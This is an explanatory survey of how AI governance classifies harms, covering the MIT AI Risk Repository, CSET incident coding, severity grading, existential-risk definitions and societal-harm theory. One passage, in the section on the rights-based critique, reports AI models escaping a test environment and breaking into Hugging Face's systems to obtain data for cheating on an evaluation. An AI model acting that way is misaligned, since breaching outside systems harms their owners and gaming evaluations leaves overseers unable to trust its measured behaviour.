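# Classifying civilisational harm in AI governance: harms that span societies and generations

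## What a harm taxonomy is and which harms count as civilisational

A harm taxonomy sorts harms into defined kinds by one or more criteria, such as victim, cause or severity. Governments, companies and academics have written dozens of taxonomies for artificial intelligence (AI), most of them since 2020. Those that record past harm usually classify single events and the people who suffered from them, such as a driver whose car crashed while steering itself or a borrower whom a bank's software wrongly turned down. A smaller and less settled body of work deals with damage to whole societies. A country might lose the ability to govern itself, the public might no longer have any source of facts that most people trust, or a skill might die out because machines have done the work for forty years. "Civilisational harm" is a name for damage of this kind.

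Categories matter in AI governance (the laws, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use AI) because people tend to act on what has a category. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, grades the severity of individual incidents, so it misses harm such as job losses that build up across many events. Comparison depends on categories too. The Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) sorts over 1,000 governance documents by the risks and other matters they cover, so it cannot show whether lawmakers have addressed or neglected a danger outside its categories. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts who should be responsible for AI risks in 24 predefined categories. For prevention, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) recommend in *The AI Risk Repository*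 that developers use the same 24 categories as a checklist in design reviews.

Shared categories also keep people from using the same word for different harms. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak personal data from its training material, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. A company could fix the leak, do nothing about surveillance, and still report that it had dealt with privacy. Regulators in different countries have the same problem on a larger scale, which is why *Name it to tame it*, a web article from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls for common definitions before common reporting.

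### Hazard, risk, harm and incident

Suppose an employer uses a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to rank job applications. Four basic terms refer to different things in this case.

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe. Here the hazard is the model's tendency to rank women's applications lower than equally good ones from men.

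A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, assesses a case similar to the hiring one, a language model whose output is biased for or against different groups. She rates the severity as "critical", because discrimination or incitement could injure several people, and the likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. For the employer, the risk is the chance that the tool shuts out good applicants, combined with how badly that would hurt them.

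The harm is the damage itself, such as a qualified woman losing an interview she would otherwise have had. An incident is a single event that can be dated, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, such as the hiring round in March when the software ranked her last.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) use "incident" only for actual harm and classify near misses as "hazards". They therefore treat a hazard as an event, whereas Khlaaf treats it as a condition. Their definition of an incident covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It includes "series of events" partly because small incidents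 can add up to a serious one. Perset and Aranda also define an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Slow damage to a society could in principle fit these definitions, but somebody would still have to identify the events or circumstances that make it up.

Many taxonomies mix up risks and harms. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) point to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something goes wrong. They suspect that the confusion suits some companies, which can discuss speculative risks at length and say little about damage their products have already done. This worry is especially fair for civilisational harm, because much of it lies in the future or is only partly visible, so nearly everything written about it describes it as risk.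 Perset and Aranda avoid the problem by using "harm" to cover both potential and actual harm. A harm taxonomy in this wide sense can include risks, as long as readers remember that an entry is not evidence that the damage has occurred.

### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database whose current version holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

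Slattery and colleagues gathered 17,288 records from literature searches and expert suggestions. They screened 7,945 of them, using a machine-learning tool to estimate when further screening was unlikely to find anything useful, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later expert recommendations added another 31. The team extracted each risk from these documents as its original authors had presented it.

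Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers start with an existing taxonomy, try to file every risk under it, and revise the categories to accommodate what doesn't fit, repeating this until every relevant risk has a place. This is faster than inventing categories from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting taxonomy influences how researchers see everything that comes after.

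They ended up with two taxonomies, because some of the source frameworks describe what brings a risk about and others describe what it does. The Causal Taxonomy grew out of a 2016 list of pathways to dangerous AI by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and it has three axes:

- Entity, meaning who or what causes the risk. AI systems account for 42% of the coded risks and human decisions for 38%. The rest arise from the interaction of the two or have no clear cause.
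- Intent, meaning whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%.
- Timing, meaning whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, the point at which a system goes into use. Some 13% fall before and 62% after, and the other 25% span both phases or come without a stated time.

The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by effect. It started from a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which grouped language-model risks into six areas. Risks such as an AI system pursuing its own goals did not fit well into those areas, and the final Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

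| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
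| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

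The taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues has no separate domain for civilisational harm. Parts of it appear under loss of consensus reality, loss of human agency, power centralisation and the devaluation of human effort, which includes culture becoming more uniform. The domains overlap, but each risk was filed under the single subdomain that fitted best, so a disinformation campaign that erodes trust in elections counts once, under either misinformation or malicious actors. One source framework had an entry for "damage to political and economic institutions", which plainly describes civilisational harm. Slattery and colleagues left it out of the causal coding because it was too broad. That was reasonable for their purpose, since nobody can say whether a human or a machine "causes" something so general, but it shows how a careful scheme can leave out a broad harm.

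The timing axis records a stage in the life of the AI system and does not separate brief damage from lasting damage. A fake photograph that a newspaper corrects the next morning and a surveillance network that keeps a government in power for fifty years are both "post-deployment". The other two axes do not make that distinction either, and Slattery and colleagues say that the repository does not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks. Perset and Aranda come closer with a table of eleven dimensions of harm, drawn from over 30 frameworks and legal instruments. It includes reversibility, recurrence (one-off or cumulative) and timeframe (short, medium or long term). They left the detailed categories within each dimension for later work.

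### Civilisational, catastrophic and existential

A workable definition of civilisational harm is damage to the institutions, knowledge, culture or human control that whole societies depend on, usually lasting beyond the generation that caused it. Shorter-lived damage can also count, such as when a society loses its independent courts and rebuilds them within thirty years.

There is no agreed standard for classifying civilisational harm, and new schemes keep appearing with their own vocabulary. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists more than 66 kinds of harm, including attacks on social institutions and the manipulation of truth and knowledge. The EU's AI Act uses a related term, "systemic risk", which it ties to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks), as quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic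 Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). A society could presumably also lose skills or self-government through thousands of modest, single-purpose systems, and the European term would not cover that.

"Catastrophic" describes the scale of a harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, apply it to harm that affects roughly 10% of the world's population but still allows for eventual recovery. Their historical examples include the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Other writers use far lower thresholds. Saeri and colleagues include harm that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. One definition cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* requires only thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds cannot be compared exactly because they measure different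 things (people affected in one case, people killed in the others), but a large industrial accident might meet the last and fall far short of the first. None of these definitions requires a catastrophe to be sudden, although it may well be.

Grey and Segerie define an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, either because everyone is dead or because something has permanently closed off better futures. A US statute published on govinfo limits the term to human extinction and uses a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A worldwide dictatorship that no later generation could remove would count as existential under Grey and Segerie's definition, but at most as a global catastrophe under the statute.

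Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do the most to pull these ideas apart. They name three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost all meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic way to get it back. Let E stand for reaching at least one endpoint, C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q for the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once C has happened. Then

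P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

The first term covers disasters from which humanity fails to recover. The second covers existential outcomes that occur without such a disaster. For example, people might hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until the institutions through which they could object or change course no longer worked. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no numbers to either term. The equation only keeps track of the two, but because it includes the second term explicitly, nobody can set that term to zero without saying so.

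They also separate how long a collapse lasts from whether a society can recover from it. Essential capacities might stay reduced for centuries and still be recoverable, and a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that the loss is permanent. Civilisational harm, as defined above, requires neither mass death nor permanence. Saeri and colleagues would class a pandemic that killed a million people as catastrophic, but it could leave courts, schools and parliaments much as they were and so cause little civilisational harm. The disappearance of independent journalism over two generations might kill nobody and still be civilisational. It would become existential only if the loss were permanent and deep enough to curtail humanity's future. Permanent disempowerment is both civilisational and existential.

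People have tried to classify civilisational harm in four ways. Some start with the person hurt in each incident, as the incident databases do, and hope that enough entries will show what is happening to a society as a whole. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who distinguishes societal harm from individual and collective harm, starts with the shared interest that is harmed. A third approach classifies harm by how many generations it reaches and whether anyone can undo it, and a fourth by how it comes about, such as through one decisive blow or many small ones. More basic questions are also unsettled, including whether people today can harm people who do not yet exist, and who gets to decide that a cultural change is a loss when later generations may prefer it. People also disagree on whether slow, widespread harm can be graded at all, and whether legislators should act on it before they can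 measure it.

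## Classifying harm by the person hurt in each incident

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised this one too late. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) uses the crash as a clear case of harm from AI. Someone died on a known date, investigators could find out why, and a company could be held responsible. People who want every recorded harm tied to an identifiable victim and event would like all evidence on AI to be this solid.

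The case for classifying harm by the person hurt begins with the fact that such harm can be verified. A third party can confirm a broken arm or a stopped benefit payment long afterwards, and people who disagree about much else will usually agree that it happened. A specific event also has traceable causes. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 incidents, found six routes to harm, and checked them against a random sample of 200. People may build a system to do harm, misuse one meant for something else, or attack one. Without such intent, the system may fail, the humans supervising it may fail, or a system that works as designed may do damage where it is used. Better security helps against attackers but not when a system does harm while working as designed. Hoffmann also found that harm depended only weakly on how capable the model was. Many cases involved modest,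 single-purpose systems, which a regulator focused on powerful future models could easily overlook.

Identifiable victims can also get a remedy. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2026) expects people to enforce AI rules through local courts, with help from legal aid and community justice workers. A judge can order a tax office to repay a family, but it is hard to think of a court order that would restore public trust. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 9,705 news articles to classify how people and organisations have responded to AI incidents, which would make little sense without particular events to respond to. Many supporters of this approach add that speculation about the future draws attention away from people whom AI has already hurt.

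### How CSET annotators code an incident

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed its AI Harm Framework after its staff annotated about 100 incidents. In one of Hoffmann and Frase's examples, the Dutch tax authority used a fraud-prediction system and wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on child benefits.

1. Identify the entity that suffered. It can be a person, a group, a company, a place, a piece of infrastructure or the natural environment. Here it is the accused families.
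2. Decide whether harm definitely occurred (a "harm event") or reasonably could have (a "harm issue"). The families lost their benefits and many fell into debt, so this was an event. A pedestrian who jumps clear of a car at the last second has had a near miss, which is a type of harm issue.
3. Look for a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of the AI system. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had behaved differently. A driverless train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so that crash does not count.
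4. Check that the system was AI. Users of the framework choose their own definition. CSET's includes machine learning and leaves out statistical formulas and fixed rules.
5. Sort the harm as tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is material and therefore observable, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property. Intangible harm includes bias, loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms. The Dutch families' debts were tangible. The model also treated a second nationality as a warning sign, and that unequal treatment was intangible.

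The fourth step can exclude harm to many people. For decades, American doctors estimated kidney function with an equation that adjusted for race and so underestimated the risk to Black patients. The equation probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people, but CSET does not record it because it is not AI. That is a reasonable limit for a database about AI, although the distinction would matter little to the patients.

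CSET applies the framework to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The AIID held 1,460 incidents according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then review their work, according to the AIID's *CSETv0*. The annotators still disagree, mostly about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this disappointed the fans, while others would say it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress.

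CSET applies looser standards to intangible harm. A tangible harm must have a specific victim who could in principle be identified, but an intangible harm needs only a description of the group affected. For example, Google's advertising system showed adverts for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names common among Black Americans, and CSET accepts people with those names as the harmed group. Its annotators also do not try to separate intangible harm that has happened from intangible harm that might happen, because news reports seldom contain enough detail. The framework can therefore include damage to democratic norms, but the evidence for it is less persuasive than in the Uber case.

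### How the MIT AI Incident Tracker grades severity

CSET's framework establishes that a harm occurred and what kind it was, but Hoffmann and Frase left severity for later. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity grades. It covers 1,600 incidents from the same database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Language models assign the grades because there are too many reports for people to read.

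Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original procedure. In one request, the model summarises the incident, lists the reported harms and classifies the incident under the MIT risk taxonomies. In a separate request, it grades the severity of each kind of harm. For this second step the model receives only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original news stories had led to wrong classifications.

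Mylius began with ten categories based on CSET's: physical harm, financial loss, damage to property, damage to infrastructure, damage to the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and invasion of privacy. The current version, set out in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, adds three: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, harm to what people know or can find out), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Every incident gets a grade in all 13, from 1 (negligible, or no reported harm of that kind) to 5 (catastrophic). A hospital chatbot that leaked patient records might get a 3 for privacy, a 2 for psychological harm and a 1 for everything else. Mylius does not treat grades in different categories as equivalent, so a 4 for privacy is not supposed to be as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

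The severity grades are rough. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give. In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers agreed only modestly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is encouraging for automation, but the reviewers' agreement is a weak standard and ten incidents is a very small sample. The pilot also used ten categories of harm, apparently the original ones, so it did not test whether two experts would agree on epistemic harm, the new category closest to the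 loss of shared knowledge.

### A taxonomy for the public

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) thought that existing taxonomies served officials and engineers but were of little use to anyone else. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, they present one that they wanted journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens to be able to use to report what had happened to them. More than 25 volunteers built it from over 1,500 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies.

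Their taxonomy has nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These divide into 69 specific harms, and an annotator can assign as many to an incident as apply. The annotator marks each harm as "actual" if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, or "potential" if they suggest that it is reasonably likely.

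Between February and April 2024 the working group tested drafts in nine rounds, producing over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among annotators on which 1 is perfect. The group took a low score as a sign that a definition was probably unclear, and revised it before the next round. This is a sensible way to improve definitions, but it did not show whether the general public could use the taxonomy, as intended. The annotators all belonged to the group writing the definitions, and Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tried the taxonomy.

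Several of the 69 harms are societal, including cultural dispossession (the erasure of ways of speaking or joking, for example), historical revisionism, and a "chilling effect" that makes journalists and judges censor themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues also separate the deterioration of one person's health from damage to public health, while noting that enough of the first will probably cause the second. So a scheme built from incidents can include categories for damage to a society, but annotators still need an incident to apply them to. If a dialect faded over thirty years because every voice assistant used the standard language, there might never be a news report to label.

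### The rights-based critique

Abercrombie and colleagues call taxonomies "political projects". Domino and Weedon (2026) make a similar point in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, which criticises how companies and governments talk about AI. They argue that risk reflects people's choices about what to name, measure and deal with, rather than being an objective property of a model, and that these choices affect whose harm gets attention and who has to answer for it. A company's taxonomy usually helps it set priorities and comply with regulations, and publishing the taxonomy can also influence which risks everyone else takes seriously.

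One of Domino and Weedon's examples is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Headlines described a rogue agent. Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, although they listed several human decisions about the test's design that contributed to the incident. Domino and Weedon think that if people see the model itself as the source of danger, responsibility passes to the laboratories and their technical experts, and questions about rights and compensation are neglected. They want to know what AI is already doing to "people, communities, and their rights". In October 2026 a coalition of 80 organisations and individuals endorsed an open letter from the MAP-AI project that also called for human rights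 to be central to AI governance.

The critique is convincing within its scope, but it also applies to incident databases. In March 2023, over 99% of the reports in the AIID were in English, and Hoffmann warns that a collection based on journalism overrepresents attention-grabbing cases. Counting rules matter too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three databases into 1,901 incidents to compare them with company disclosures, and it counts the same harm by different actors as separate incidents. Anyone counting events needs a rule of this kind, but under this one, layoffs at 100 firms would make 100 entries, none of which would record that a profession was disappearing.

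A classification scheme can reflect a concern for rights without being limited to individuals. For example, each citizen has the right to vote in free elections, so a rigged election harms individual citizens as well as the whole country. Domino and Weedon's question about communities would cover both kinds of harm. They object to categories that leave out the people affected, which a taxonomy of civilisational harm may or may not do.

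### Does talk of long-range danger distract from present harm?

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. One version of the claim behind it is that frightening stories about the future make the public care less about present harm. The other version concerns institutions. In *UN Global Digital Compact*, for example, the digital rights group Access Now describes the growing influence of people aligned with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with billionaire backers, as a threat to governance based on human rights.

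Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

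| Effect of reading about existential risk | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and a dash marks one they do not report. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about existential risk. Only one figure in the other three rows is negative, whereas all of them would be if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms. That figure comes from Study 2, where participants who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points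 out of ten. The result narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Across the groups in Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or misinformation. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do, and it isn't direct evidence about lawmakers or funders. Participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, but lawmakers have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented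 harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds gaps between the steps of the institutional version. Even if talk of existential risk and investment in AI rose together, the talk may not have caused the investment, since the release of ChatGPT could explain both. Nor would more investment necessarily draw effort away from present harm. Settling this would require comparing budgets, hiring and legislative time before and after existential risk became a prominent subject.

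Warnings of doom may not be very effective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about more immediate problems, such as disruption to jobs and damage to mental health.

The distraction argument sets present harms against future ones. Even if talk of extinction did draw attention away from present victims, that would be no reason to leave out harm that is both present and diffuse. Job losses, for example, which Hoes and Gilardi counted among the immediate risks, are happening to a whole workforce and may never appear as an incident.

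### Harm that builds up across many events

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its Tracker misses diffuse harm such as labour displacement. If a firm replaces 40 call-centre workers with software and a newspaper reports it, the Tracker might record a modest financial loss. If 5,000 firms do the same, most will never make the news, and no entry will record that the occupation has disappeared. Hoffmann gives other examples that rarely appear as separate incidents, including AI's energy use, the effect on education when students rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

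Adding a category does not solve this. The Tracker has always had one for environmental damage, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that only one incident in an earlier version scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. The count may be low because power stations and water use seldom produce "incidents", so it does not show that AI hardly affects the environment.

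Defenders of the approach can reply that reports of individual incidents can reveal wider patterns when combined. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) cites VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report of a fever proves very little, so investigators look for patterns across many reports. The Tracker already shows some such patterns. For example, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, although voluntary reporting makes these trends uncertain.

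*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases. One criterion allows officials to assess incidents with a common root cause together, much as EU rules already require banks to combine related computer failures. In one case, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues judged the whole pattern to be a 4 or 5 and escalated it. Measured strictly against the scale's written descriptions, however, the case reached only level 3, in several categories at once, and there was no rule for combining categories.

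Aggregation works less well for what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", which are harms already happening to large populations with no clear beginning or end, such as the gradual erosion of reliable information. Officials would miss these harms if they never raised an alarm, but a permanent alarm would be meaningless. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and act when the losses exceed a set limit. AI regulators would respond to an unusual change in the rate of harm. They would first need agreed categories and a continuous supply of data, most of which AI developers hold.

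Aggregation also depends on somebody noticing the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some incidents become known only if the people affected report them. A parent wrongly accused of fraud knows that something has happened, but a school-leaver has no incident to report when a junior job no longer exists and so is never advertised.

Group claims face a related difficulty. In a class action or similar lawsuit, many people with much the same injury sue together, which makes even small losses worth pursuing. The Dutch families would be natural claimants because the same authority wrongly accused all of them using the same system. Displaced workers would have a much harder time because thousands of employers may each have made a lawful decision to buy software, and no single employer ended the occupation. A successful group claim also compensates people only for what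 each of them has lost. If Smuha is right that a society can suffer harm beyond the sum of its members' losses, the claim would not cover that harm, however many people joined it.

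## Classifying harm by the shared institution or ability that is damaged

Some legal scholars and AI researchers believe that a society has interests of its own, such as honest elections and independent courts. They would classify harms by which of these interests AI damages, and look for individual victims afterwards, if at all.

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) develops this view for European law. Smuha uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest". An interest is anything in which someone has a stake, so harm includes the breach of a right as well as a broken leg. Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm by whose interest is damaged, and her main example is a biased facial recognition system.

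- Individual harm: the system misidentifies a Black woman and the police wrongly stop her. One identifiable person has suffered.
- Collective harm: the system does the same to many people of colour. They may be strangers to one another, and the harm is the sum of what each of them suffers.
- Societal harm: everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. The system sets back that interest too.

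Democracy, like equality, is one of three shared interests that Smuha discusses. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a consultancy used Facebook data to target voters according to their personalities. A manipulated voter may have a claim under data protection law, but everyone else in the country also has to live with the result of the election. Consent doesn't solve this, because a company can use data that one person agreed to share to target someone else.

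Smuha's other example is the rule of law. Officials use AI to help decide who gets a welfare payment, whom to investigate for tax fraud, or how likely an offender is to commit another crime. If they cannot tell whether the software has applied the law correctly, they cannot properly answer for the decision. An official with a long backlog may also approve whatever the software recommends. People who never go to court are harmed too, because they rely on public bodies to act lawfully.

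Societal harm tends to appear late. Manipulating one voter has no visible effect, and a country may take years to notice that its elections no longer work. The harm also accumulates, so a practice that does little damage when one company tries it once may do a great deal when hundreds use it every day. It usually has many contributors, whom Smuha finds at three levels: the components of an AI system, which different firms may have built; the people within the organisation that uses it; and the network of organisations that use such systems, where the harm may have no single cause.

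Human rights law fits such harm poorly, because a court usually requires a particular person to show what she has suffered. Smuha cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who says the damage is to the "social and moral foundations" that make rights possible. Smuha doesn't consider human rights obsolete, though. She argues that most of them have a societal side, and campaigners have sometimes used them to win cases about shared problems, such as the 2019 *Urgenda* case on Dutch climate policy.

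### Why lawsuits by individuals leave a gap

When Smuha wrote, EU law relied mainly on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, and she names three problems with that. A quiz app might sell a voter's answers to a political campaign, which could then send her messages designed to keep her at home on election day.

- The knowledge gap problem: she probably doesn't know what happened, because she can see neither the software nor how the campaign uses it. If she suspects something, she still has to prove that the messages affected her.
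- The threshold problem: even if she finds out, one lost vote is a small injury, and a lawsuit would cost her far more than she could hope to gain.
- The egocentrism problem: she may have agreed to share her data because she liked the quiz. That was reasonable from her own point of view, but it ignored the effect on everyone else, and it makes it harder for others to bring a claim on her behalf.

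These are good reasons for public enforcement, and Smuha borrows several forms of it from environmental law. But these reasons do not show that a society has interests beyond those of its members. An energy company's billing software could overcharge ten million customers by a few pence a month. Hardly anyone would notice, nobody would sue over so little, and the small print might even allow it. All three problems would arise, even though the harm is only the customers' small losses added together.

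### Is societal harm anything more than harm to people?

Smuha holds that societal harm goes "over and above the sum of individual interests". A sceptic would reply that a society cannot suffer. Courts and elections matter because people live better with them, and if a court's decline never made anyone's life worse, it is hard to see what the harm would be. Smuha's own example of facial recognition partly supports the sceptic. She describes equal treatment as an interest that individuals share, so the system may only be harming more people than it scans, which would make the harm collective rather than societal, with millions of victims instead of thousands.

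Examining people one at a time would miss some harms, even if all harm ultimately falls on people. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al.) gives two examples from earlier work: subtle political manipulation could change an election result without violating anyone's rights, and fake online content lowers general trust without directly harming any one person. If a campaign nudges 50,000 voters in a close election, each changed vote is a trivial loss to the voter, but together they change the government. Adding up the trivial losses gives the wrong answer because the outcome depends on how the votes combine. The sceptic can still count what the new government does to each citizen, but somebody must first notice that the election went wrong to know that those effects belong in the total.

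Jun-E Tan thinks Smuha leaves the boundary between collective and societal harm unclear, and suggested a way to draw it in a 2023 blog post for the London School of Economics. Tan treats society as a network of dots joined by lines, which stand for relationships. Individual harm damages one dot, collective harm damages many similar dots, and societal harm damages the lines. For instance, two neighbours who see different political news may stop trusting each other even if neither is harmed individually. Tan's example is political advertising on climate issues in Europe, which went disproportionately to younger users, so that young and old saw different versions of the debate. Tan more or less acknowledges that it is a guess whether this damaged relations between them.

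The picture explains why a loss of trust might not appear in anyone's medical or financial records. It is less helpful for other shared goods, since a country could lose the last engineers who understand its old power stations without any relationship being damaged. A ruined friendship is still bad for the two friends, so the sceptic could accept the picture.

In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) classify the harm that AI can do through people's emotions into four levels: the individual, the group, third parties and society. They argue that harms at the higher levels differ in kind from those below and are not sums of them. At the group level, they cite studies in which models attributed sadness more readily to women and anger to Black people. At the third-party level, a chatbot that always agrees with its users can make them surer that they were right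 in a quarrel and less willing to end it, which hurts friends who have never used the chatbot. At the level of society, content designed to provoke rage can divide a population.

Ifländer and colleagues' framework doesn't quite support the claim. They define an affective harm as an effect on a person's emotional states or functioning, so any such harm to a society has to occur through effects on people. Some labels in their table of harms also recur across levels. For systems that detect emotions, the table lists the same two long-term harms for a group and for a society, violation of privacy and "affective inauthenticity", which roughly means that people's feelings come to reflect the system's influence more than their own history. The hurt friend is an identifiable individual, so his case shows that it is a mistake to look only at users, but not that the harm is irreducible to harm to individuals.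 The most promising example is the undermining of political structures, which they list only for society, but they don't test whether it amounts to more than its effects on individuals.

A taxonomy can leave the philosophical question unanswered, because it relies only on the more modest claim that collecting individual cases will miss some harms. The election example is enough to support that claim. The taxonomy does need a rule against double counting. If the police wrongly stop 300 people, a database might list 300 individual harms and one loss of equal treatment. Listing both is fine as a description, but adding them into a single total could count some of the damage twice.

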